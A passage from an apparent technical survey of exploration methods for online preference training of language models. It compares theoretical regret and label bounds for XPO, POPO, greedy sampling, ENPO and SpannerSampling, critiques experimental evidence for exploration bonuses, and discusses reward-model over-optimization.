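2. Use the resulting policy as the new sampler and run POPO again, starting from the reference policy.
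3. Repeat for about $R_{\max}$ stages in total and return the last policy.

For example, suppose the sampler starts at reward 0, the best response has reward 5, and every stage brings the policy's win rate against the sampler within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

| Stage | Reward of the sampler's response | Best response's win rate | Reward the policy is sure to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
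| 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 2.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 94.7% | 3.83 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 76.3% | 4.51 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 62.1% | 4.59 |

Guaranteeing 4.59 against the original sampler alone would require a win rate within 0.34 points of the best possible. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of 0.34 points takes about 880 labels, whereas the four stages together take about 70.

The resulting bound on the number of labels, up to logarithmic factors, is

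$$\frac{d\, R_{\max}^{7} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. At $R_{\max} = 5$, $R_{\max}^7$ is 78,125, compared with 485 million for XPO's factor. At 10, the figures are 10 million and $2 \times 10^{17}$. (Both comparisons leave out constants.)

The bound assumes that the win probability is linear in $d$ known features of the pair, although under the Bradley-Terry model it is an S-shaped function of the reward gap. Representing this probability linearly can take far more features than representing the reward, and perhaps more still as the reward range widens and the curve gets steeper, so $d$ may hide some of the dependence on $R_{\max}$. Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that replaces $d$ with a general measure of complexity.

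The KL weight has to be small as well. POPO's preference regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(T/d)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)} + \beta\, T\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the second part grows in proportion to $T$ unless $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. In Proposition 2.1 the divergence is $1/(8\beta)$, so the second part is $T/8$. The most that any policy could lose there is about 0.122 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing in the very example that motivated deliberate exploration, while XPO's theorem does cover it. With a fixed reference policy the problem disappears as $\beta$ falls. A response with a reference probability of one in a million contributes a divergence of only 14.

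The bonus as written requires new samples from the policy at every gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the policy's own response and kept

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(-\hat r_\pi(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

which lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, as XPO's term does for reference responses, but with a push that fades as they become rare. They prove that the two bonuses differ by at most a multiple of $\beta$, so the regret bound survives with a slightly larger second part.

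### When greedy sampling is enough

Other theorems seem to make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a loop with no bonus at all. Each round compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, fits a reward to all the labels by maximum likelihood, and adopts the policy that is optimal for that reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order

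$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The *eluder dimension* $d$ measures how often a new pair can surprise a reward function that agrees with all the earlier ones. Regret that grows as $\log T$ is far better than the usual $\sqrt T$. Wu and colleagues credit an earlier logarithmic bound to Zhao et al. (2025), but that algorithm was optimistic and observed rewards directly, so it is not evidence for greedy sampling.

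The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top response, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated rewards can make it choose a response that is 0.1 worse. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly with the estimate. If $e$ is the error in the reward and is small compared with $\beta$, the shortfall is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}(e)}{2\beta}$$

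The shortfall is proportional to the squared error, which falls as $1/t$ after $t$ labels, so the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\log T$.

The penalty also replaces the bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

No candidate policy can rule out a response that the reference policy sometimes gives, and none can depend on responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives. Ordinary sampling therefore covers everything eventually, at a cost of up to $e^{1/\beta}$. For small $\beta$ this factor is enormous. XPO's error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ without such a factor, so if all other factors are left out, the greedy guarantee becomes the stronger one only after $e^{2/\beta}$ labels:

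| KL weight $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Labels before the greedy bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |

At $\beta = 1$, exploration has little benefit. Even offline data is enough, since Wu and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a greedy fit to a fixed dataset grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, multiplied by about $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ and by a factor that measures how poorly the dataset covers the reference policy. At the KL weights in common use, neither this guarantee nor the online one is of practical value.

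The greedy results don't conflict with Proposition 2.1. In that example, the policy equals the reference policy until the better response is sampled, so drawing the second response from the reference policy changes nothing, and the greedy algorithm can take just as long as online DPO to find the better response. Its worst-case regret is at least of order $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, which is below the upper bound of $e^{1/\beta}$ but still exponential. The logarithmic growth of the regret matters more than this exponential factor when $\beta$ is fixed and the run is long enough, but the exponential factor dominates when $\beta$ is small and labels are limited.

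The exponential is a worst case. The proof uses it only as a limit on the ratio of probabilities, so if every policy that training could produce stayed within a factor of 100 of the reference policy, the bound would presumably depend on 100 instead. This may be why plain online sampling often does well in practice. The simulations by Wu and colleagues use six possible actions and only $\beta = 1$, so they don't test the difficult case. In these simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism but converged at a similar rate.

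### Preferences that no single reward explains

Suppose labellers have the kind of cyclic preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, and choose A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each. A policy that always answers A then loses 70% of its comparisons with one that always answers C. *Nash learning from human feedback* therefore treats training as a game between two policies:

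$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat once the penalties are counted. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium does too. The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from the equilibrium by how well the strongest opponent does against it.

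Wu and colleagues extend their greedy result to this game, again with the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar failure for INPO, a standard iterative method that samples from its own changing policy. In the paper's example, the gap stays above a constant with probability at least $1-\delta$ while the total number of samples is below roughly $\delta e^{1/(4\beta)}/4$. For a failure probability of at least 90%, this threshold is about 6,700 samples at $\beta = 0.02$ and 1.8 billion at $\beta = 0.01$.

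Exploration is harder in a game because the duality gap depends on opponents that the policy may never have met. Any amount of data on the policy's own responses can leave a winning reply undiscovered. The algorithm that Nan and colleagues propose, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), therefore trains a second policy, the *explorer*, to find such replies. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimate how often each response collected so far beats the current policy.
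2. Fit the next policy to these win rates, with an added term that raises the probability of the current policy's own recent responses.
3. Choose a new explorer.

The added term in step 2 has the opposite sign to XPO's. It keeps the policy close to the previous one, so that the exploration doesn't destabilize training. All of the exploration comes from the explorer, which maximizes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t-1}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{explorer}}[g]\big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{\text{past rounds}} \operatorname{avg}\,(g_1 - g_2)^2}, \qquad g = \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi}$$

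where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the values of $g$ for the two responses in a past pair. This is a confidence radius for policies instead of linear rewards. It is large if some alternative policy $\pi$ differs strongly from the new policy $\pi_t$ on the explorer's responses while the two agree on all the pairs collected so far.

ENPO's regret grows as $\sqrt T$, and its dependence on the KL weight is about $1/\beta^2$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by about 100, whereas a bound exponential in $1/\beta$ would grow by a factor of $e^{90}$. But $T$ counts rounds, and in round $t$ ENPO re-estimates the win rates of about $t^2$ stored responses, using $t$ labels for each. A run of 100 rounds takes about 26 million labels. The error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ while the total number of labels grows as $T^4$, so halving the error takes 256 times as many labels, compared with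 four times as many for XPO. Nan and colleagues say they did not optimize the batch size and better sampling might reduce it.

The assumptions are stronger too. The policy class has to contain both the equilibrium and the exact next step from nearly every policy in the class. Finding the explorer means searching over pairs of policies, so the version for language models uses a surrogate that needs less computation, but the proof doesn't cover it.

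A second algorithm, BENPO, has regret of order $d\log(T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)/\beta$, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate preference functions and $d$ again measures their complexity. This bound is logarithmic in $T$ without the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, so that factor comes from greedy sampling and isn't required for a logarithmic rate. BENPO avoids it by searching all possible responses to a prompt for the most uncertain one and by solving the game exactly in every round, neither of which is feasible for text.

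### Fewer labels but not less computation

All of these bounds are on the number of labels. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster (who also co-wrote the XPO paper), Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) also count the responses the algorithm has to generate. They study log-linear policies with $d$ features and use numerical rewards instead of comparisons, though they say their main algorithm extends readily to comparisons. In their setting, an algorithm may sample from any policy in the class but can get feedback only on responses it has generated.

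With rewards between 0 and 1 and at least $1/\beta^3$ features, they prove that some problems require at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{ref}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

generated responses, unless the algorithm gets feedback on a constant fraction of all possible responses. The proof hides one good response that the reference policy rarely gives. Other policies in the class rarely give it either, except those whose parameters already point almost exactly at it. The algorithm can search the parameter space, which takes time exponential in $d$, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears. In the two-response example this bound has no force, because trying both responses is easy.

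Low coverability can therefore reduce the number of labels an algorithm needs, but not the number of samples it must generate. If a good answer appears once in a million samples, finding it may take about a million samples, even if the algorithm needs labels for only a few hundred of them.

The *SpannerSampling* algorithm of Foster and colleagues comes close to this limit, up to polynomial factors, while using few labels:

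1. For each prompt, draw many pairs from the reference policy, and request feedback only when the uncertainty $\|\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ exceeds a threshold. Then move on to the next prompt.
2. Fit a reward to the feedback, and set its estimate to zero for any pair whose uncertainty is still above the threshold.
3. Sample from the policy that this reward implies by drawing from the reference policy and keeping each response with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Get feedback on the result, and repeat from step 2.

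The number of labels is polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on $C_{\text{ref}}$. The number of generated responses is proportional to $C_{\text{ref}}$ times the square of the number of labels. Using the trained policy also takes a lot of compute, because each answer requires about $C_{\text{ref}}$ draws from the reference policy.

XPO and similar methods avoid this overhead by storing everything they learn in the model's parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores only with policies from the class, and returns one of them, cannot be efficient in both labels and running time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $C_{\text{ref}}$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. A better optimizer therefore could not make XPO's non-convex loss easy to minimize in every case.

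Exploring within a response can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a good answer has 20 steps and the reference policy takes each correct step half the time. A complete good answer then appears about once in a million samples, but an algorithm that can restart from any partial answer needs only a few attempts per step. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind that depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. It requires the optimal policy to have a log-linear form at every token, a stronger assumption than the same form for whole responses.

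## How much the bonus methods gained in experiments

The theorems concern the number of labels a method needs to reach a given quality. Most experiments with exploration bonuses instead give every method the same number of labels and compare the final scores. The bonus methods usually score higher than plain online DPO, but often by no more than the difference between two runs of the same method.

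### The common test bed

Most of the experiments reuse the three-round recipe of Dong and colleagues, but with only two responses per prompt. The starting model is usually a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes a Mistral model with 7 billion. The labeller is a reward or preference model of about the same size. With about 20,000 prompts per round, a full run uses about 60,000 labels.

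The *held-out win rate* is the share of new prompts on which the labelling model prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's. It is 50% before training.

Two public benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge instead. *AlpacaEval 2* compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. *Arena-Hard* uses 500 difficult prompts from real users. According to Xie and colleagues, such benchmarks agree about 90% with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

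Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a different judge reveal little about a training method, because in practice the people who label the data would also judge the result. That would be a good reason to prefer the held-out win rate if people had labelled the data. When a reward model labels it instead, a second judge gives some check on whether the policy has learned anything beyond that model's quirks.

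### Gains over plain DPO

In the first test of XPO, in 2024, Xie and colleagues compared it with plain DPO after each round:

| | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Round 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| Round 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| Round 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

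XPO's win rate was about two points higher on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues caution that changing only the random seed can shift these win rates by three to four points, and they ran each method once. Plain online training accounts for about 90% of XPO's total improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

They also evaluated the final model of Dong and colleagues, which came from the same starting model and prompts but used the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2, above XPO, and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, below even plain DPO. The methods therefore rank differently on two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. On nine academic benchmarks, XPO scored higher than plain DPO on five and lower on four. The largest difference was in school mathematics (GSM8K), where DPO fell from 77.8 to 72.9 between the first and third rounds while XPO stayed near 76. Chen and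 colleagues later repeated the comparison with another labeller, and neither method's performance declined.

The next table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after three rounds. The two methods in each row used the same starting model, labeller and number of labels (about 60,000).

| Method | Tested by | Plain DPO | With the bonus | Gain | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Xie and colleagues | 27.33 | 29.35 | 2.0 | none |
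| XPO | Chen and colleagues | 36.10 | 38.23 | 2.1 | none reported |
| SE-POPO | Chen and colleagues | 36.10 | 40.12 | 4.0 | none reported |
| DEPO | Zhang, Tang and colleagues | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 5.4 | spread reported |
| GEB, three variants | Li and colleagues | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 | −0.8 to 2.6 | none on this benchmark |

(SELM and VPO appear in the side-by-side test below. None of these four papers tested COPO or ENPO.)

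Only the gains are comparable between papers, because plain DPO's score ranges from 25.7 to 36.1, a wider spread than any gain in the table. Different labellers could explain some of this spread, but the evaluations also seem to differ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model that none of these groups trained, scored 32.58 when Xie and colleagues evaluated it and 22.92 when Chen and colleagues did.

A high score on this benchmark is also limited evidence of general ability. SE-POPO scored 40.12, slightly above the 39.30 that Chen and colleagues list for a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. But on their nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO, XPO and DPO all scored within 1.3 points of one another.

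### What the first round can and can't show

In the first round, every method draws its responses from the starting model, so a bonus can't yet have changed what the labeller sees. Any difference between methods in that round comes from the loss or from chance. XPO trailed DPO after the first round and led after the second, which fits the idea that exploration works through better data. Its bonus weight was zero in the third round, so the extra gain there had to come from the earlier rounds or from the responses that the changed policy wrote.

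The results for SE-POPO are mixed. With the training labeller as judge, its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval's prompts fell from 1.9 points after one round to 1.1 after three. On held-out prompts, its lead grew from 0.1 to 1.0 points. Its answers were 9% longer than DPO's after the first round, which may have helped it because the judge's scores were not corrected for length.

Tuning may explain part of the early lead. Chen and colleagues tried five bonus weights in the first round and picked the one that performed best on AlpacaEval, the benchmark where they report their largest gain. Plain DPO has no bonus weight, so they couldn't select its result this way. Even if the weight had no effect, the best of five runs would beat a single run by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

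In these experiments, the bonus weight chosen for XPO was 0.001 in the first round, 100 times the weight that Xie and colleagues used, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was almost the same. The bonus may therefore matter less than the gain suggests, although the experiments also differed in the labeller, the batch size and the handling of the reference policy.

DEPO has the largest gain in the table, but the two papers that report its baselines can't count as independent measurements of them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both give average rewards for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO after each round, on two sets of prompts. Of these 18 pairs of figures, 13 are identical to two decimal places and the others differ by at most 0.04. The stated spreads are between 0.10 and 0.37, so fresh runs would very rarely agree this closely.

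The KL weight could also account for DEPO's small lead over SE-POPO. DEPO's main results use $\beta = 0.03$, whereas Chen and colleagues trained SE-POPO at 0.1. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran DEPO at 0.1, it won 92.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts, against 92.4% for SE-POPO. This similarity agrees with the earlier calculation that DEPO's record of past comparisons barely affects its practical loss, since the two methods have similar bonuses without that record.

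DEPO's results are also sensitive to the bonus weight. Its held-out win rate was 74.1% at the chosen weight and 72.4% at twice that weight, about the same as plain DPO's 72.5%. Someone who applied the method to a new model without tuning the weight could easily miss the whole gain.

### A side-by-side test with repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran the most useful comparison because they trained all the main bonus methods on the same data with the same labeller, and repeated some runs. They tested a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model, drawing 64 responses to each prompt to measure the held-out win rate. The table gives results under the usual KL penalty, first from the main experiment and then as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

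| Method | Llama | Mistral | Llama, five runs | Mistral, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 73.11 | 78.42 | 72.89 ± 0.86 | 77.49 ± 1.32 |
| SELM | 74.19 | 77.56 | | |
| XPO | 72.40 | 79.71 | | |
| VPO | 71.61 | 78.57 | | |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 74.34 | 81.00 | 73.90 ± 1.10 | 80.60 ± 0.96 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 74.76 | 80.00 | 74.36 ± 0.92 | 79.69 ± 1.10 |
| GEB, inverse hyperbolic tangent | 74.98 | 79.71 | 74.55 ± 1.02 | 79.60 ± 1.01 |

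SELM, XPO and VPO showed no consistent advantage over plain DPO. SELM was the best of the three on Llama and the worst on Mistral. XPO scored below DPO on Llama and above it on Mistral. Averaged over the two models, SELM was 0.1 points above DPO, XPO was 0.3 above, and VPO was 0.7 below.

Li and colleagues did not repeat these runs, but the other rows indicate how much noise to expect. If each run has a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than 2.8 points in about one comparison out of twenty. None of the differences between DPO and the three older methods is that large, so the test can't rank them or rule out a real gain of a point or two.

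The evidence for GEB is better. Over five runs, its variants gained 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama and 2.1 to 3.1 on Mistral. Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment under the Hellinger and forward-KL penalties. Across the two models, three penalties and three variants, all 18 average win rates were higher than DPO's, and 13 of the differences had a p-value below 0.05. The tests aren't independent, since each set of DPO runs is the baseline for three variants, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

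Tuning affects the main experiment here too. Li and colleagues tried five bonus weights and reported the best result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, choosing the best of five equally good runs would add about 1.2 points, close to GEB's smallest gain on Llama. The averages over repeated runs avoid this problem if the weight was fixed beforehand. Either way, those averages are the better estimate, and they are slightly lower for every method in the table, including DPO.

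GEB's gains are small compared with the effect of changing the penalty. Replacing the usual KL penalty with forward KL lowered plain DPO from 78.4% to 51.1% on Mistral, almost back to the level of the starting model, and from 73.1% to 67.4% on Llama. Li and colleagues had predicted that the uncorrected bonus would pull the policy back towards the reference. With other penalties, it did 1.2 to 3.6 points worse than DPO in three of the four cases and 0.6 points better in the fourth. These are single runs, but most agree with the prediction.

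The gains do not fully hold under a different judge. On Llama, the three GEB variants rank in the opposite order on AlpacaEval 2 from their order on held-out prompts. The $-\pi$ form, the weakest on held-out prompts, scored 28.27, while the inverse hyperbolic tangent, the strongest, scored 24.90, below plain DPO's 25.72. On MATH-500, the variants scored 68.4 to 71.0 and DPO scored 67.6. Because the benchmark has only 500 math problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

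Separating such methods reliably would take more runs than anyone has reported. With a standard deviation of one point, an experiment needs about eight runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points. Having the same chance of detecting a one-point gain would take about 17. Li and colleagues used two H200 GPUs per run, so many university groups could run experiments of this size.

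### Whether the policy's samples changed

A bonus can raise the win rate without increasing exploration, because it also changes the loss on data already collected. Li and colleagues therefore computed how probable each response sampled in the last round was under the reference policy. All three GEB variants produced more responses with a low reference probability than plain DPO did, which is the most direct evidence that a bonus changed which responses the labeller saw.

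They also measured *distinct-n*, the number of different $n$-word sequences in all the sampled text divided by the total number of such sequences:

| Sequence length | Plain DPO | GEB, $-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, inverse hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.0189 | 0.0192 | 0.0191 | 0.0192 |
| Two words | 0.2700 | 0.2694 | 0.2738 | 0.2730 |
| Three words | 0.6349 | 0.6323 | 0.6401 | 0.6391 |
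| Four words | 0.8418 | 0.8420 | 0.8448 | 0.8447 |

Li and colleagues present this as evidence of more diverse samples, but the scores differ from DPO's by less than 2%, and the $-\pi$ form scores slightly lower than DPO on two of them. The $-\pi$ form had the largest gain in win rate on Mistral, so more varied wording can hardly explain that gain.

The two measurements are compatible because a policy can favor responses that are rare under the reference policy without producing varied responses. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that answers C 97% of the time has little variety, even though C is very rare under the reference policy. GEB may likewise have changed which responses the policy favors without making them more varied. Longer responses could also explain the lower reference probabilities.

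Distinct-n also pools the text from all prompts and counts only words. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording can become more varied while the meanings grow more alike. The opposite could also happen, so GEB might have produced more varied ideas in equally varied wording. Measuring the distance in meaning between several answers to the same prompt would show whether it did. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the samples for coherence, from 0 for fully coherent to 3 for nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the GEB variants averaged 1.08 to 1.32 and DPO averaged 1.24, so the rarer responses were not noticeably less coherent.

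Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that hidden-state features varied somewhat more in DEPO's pairs than in DPO's, with ten directions accounting for 59% of the variation instead of 69%. The figure was 62% for XPO and SE-POPO, which keep no record of past labels, so most of the difference between DPO and DEPO may come from something other than DEPO's record.

A simpler way to change the comparisons is to draw one response in each pair from the reference policy, as XPO's theorem requires, but this did slightly worse in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained plain DPO for three rounds, the win rate was 89.4% with a reference response in each pair and 91.2% with both responses from the current policy. The average rewards in the same table are higher with the reference response, but they contradict the paper's main results, and two entries are probably swapped. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found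 a smaller difference for DEPO, with win rates of 91.7% with a reference response and 92.5% without one.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the weak opponent. The result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy learns best from responses close to its own. These experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ and only three rounds, so they are unlikely to reach the point where exploration stalls, which is the problem the reference response is meant to prevent.

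### Problems where correct answers are rare

On ordinary chat prompts, the starting model already writes reasonable answers, so exploration may help little. Li and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 17,000 mathematics problems. They drew two answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that also served as the reference policy, and discarded the roughly 5,000 problems where at least one answer was correct. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

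An automatic verifier decided which answers were correct, so no preference judge was involved. The score is *Pass@16*, the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

| Test | Plain DPO | GEB, $-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, inverse hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80 | 93.00 | 92.80 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 | 65.78 | 64.59 |
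| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 | 29.48 | 29.38 |
| Average | 56.94 | 61.87 | 62.75 | 62.26 |

The average gains of 4.9 to 5.8 points are well above those on chat prompts, and all three variants improved on all three tests. OlympiadBench provides the strongest evidence, with gains of 7 to 8 points on several hundred problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 or 6 points means fewer than two more problems solved.

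Pass@16 favours a policy that tries different approaches. It is a good measure of whether a policy can still produce correct answers, but it can rise without the policy producing them more often. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has an accuracy and a Pass@16 of 50%. One that solves each problem on 10% of attempts has an accuracy of 10% but a Pass@16 of 81%. Li and colleagues don't report single-answer accuracy for this test, so some of the gain may reflect more varied attempts instead of better ones.

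Some of the gain may come from penalizing wrong answers more heavily rather than from optimism, because GEB's bonus applies only to rejected responses, which here are all wrong. The natural control would be a version of DPO with a heavier penalty on the wrong answer.

The correct answers in this test were uncommon, but many were not extremely rare. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of ten passes the two-answer filter 81% of the time, and one it solves half the time passes 25% of the time. Problems that the model never solves contribute no pairs, because each pair needs a correct answer. The experiment therefore supports using a bonus when good answers appear occasionally, but it provides no evidence about the much rarer answers in Proposition 2.1.

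Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested their method on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In each comparison, the program that passed more test cases won. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt after three rounds, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Plain DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
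| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO gained 4 to 5 points over DPO on easy and medium problems but only one point on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if exploration helped most where correct answers are rarest. This model may be unable to find correct answers to the hard problems in three rounds. The figures have no error bars, and the starting model scored lower on medium problems than on hard ones, which suggests that the difficulty levels are unreliable here.

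### Fewer labels or a higher score

Labels are the main expense when training with people, so the practical measure of a bonus is how many labels it saves. A higher score after a fixed number of labels isn't enough to determine this. Plain DPO could close a two-point lead with only a few more labels if the learning curve is steep, but if the curve has flattened, it might need many more or never catch up.

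Liu and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues plotted win rate against the number of labels in their ensemble experiments, so they could state their savings as multiples. The main results for the bonus methods give scores only at the end of a round, and for GEB only after the last round. Xie and colleagues still describe XPO as matching DPO variants with significantly less preference data. This claim is based mainly on a comparison with the model of Dong and colleagues, which required the policy to generate four times as many responses. Both models trained on one pair per prompt, so the saving is in the number of responses generated and scored.

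We can roughly estimate the saving in labels from the scores at the end of each round. In the cases below, no bonus method matched DPO's third-round score after two rounds. If we assume that a bonus method's score rises linearly during the third round, we can calculate when it would have reached DPO's third-round score.

| Method and score | DPO, round 3 | Bonus method, round 2 | Bonus method, round 3 | Labels saved |
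|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 (Xie and colleagues) | 27.33 | 24.65 | 29.35 | 14% |
| XPO, Arena-Hard (Xie and colleagues) | 24.9 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 19% |
| XPO, held-out win rate (Chen and colleagues) | 72.37 | 67.31 | 73.01 | 4% |
| SE-POPO, held-out win rate (Chen and colleagues) | 72.37 | 68.24 | 73.33 | 6% |
| DEPO, held-out win rate (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) | 72.5 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 10% |

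These estimates are crude. The learning rate falls during a round, so stopping partway would not give exactly the score on the line, and seed noise affects every entry. Still, savings of 4% to 19% are far below the 50% to 80% implied by the two- to fivefold gains of Liu and colleagues, who used an ensemble to help choose which responses to compare. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used smaller models on a summarization task and updated the policy much more often. In three rounds, a bonus can change the data only twice, so longer runs with smaller batches would be a fairer test of whether it saves labels.

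## When unusual responses mislead the labeller or the reward model

Exploration that reduces the number of labels needed is of little use if it leads the policy to responses that the labeller or the reward model misjudges. Errors are most likely on unusual responses, because the data contain few similar ones. Offline methods therefore rely on pessimism, which means acting on the least favourable reward estimate that fits the data.

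The case for pessimism is that a policy trained to seek high estimated rewards also favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses are equally good, and the errors in their estimated rewards have a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, *over-optimization*, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls.

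### One response under two rules

Suppose the estimated reward is 1.0 ± 0.1 for a familiar answer and 0.8 ± 0.6 for an unusual one.

| Rule | Familiar answer | Unusual answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.0 | 0.8 | familiar |
| Optimistic | 1.1 | 1.4 | unusual |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 | 0.2 | familiar |

The optimistic rule may select a poor response, but that response then gets labelled. Suppose the familiar answer has a true reward of 1.0. The unusual answer will win 57% of comparisons with it if the unusual answer's true reward is 1.3, and 33% if it is 0.3. These two cases can be distinguished with enough labels.

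Now suppose the unusual answer is worth 0.3, but the labeller overrates it by 1.0, perhaps because a confident tone hides a mistake. It again wins 57% of the time. The labels look like those for a better answer, so collecting more of them cannot reveal the error.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for random mistakes, which average out, but has no term for mistakes the labeller makes consistently, so the fitted reward converges to the true reward plus the labeller's bias. After 100 labels on this pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20, and after 10,000 it is 0.02, but the bias is still 1.0. Confidence radii and ensemble disagreement shrink along with the standard error, so an exploration method would treat the answer as well understood. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for the biased reward multiplies the odds of the unusual answer over the familiar one by 20, whereas the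 optimal policy for the true reward would divide them by about 1,100.

### Retraining the reward model over several rounds

Fresh labels can at least correct the reward model's own errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people. A new reward model with only 70 million parameters learned from these labels, and the policy then trained on its scores for 6,000 steps of PPO. The 7-billion-parameter model also measured the true reward. Most settings were run with eight random seeds.

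In the first round, the true reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at such distances for policies restarted from that model. The small model's scores also moved closer to the large model's with each round. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. In every round, the two models' score distributions became less similar again at high KL divergence, after the policy moved beyond the responses in its latest data.

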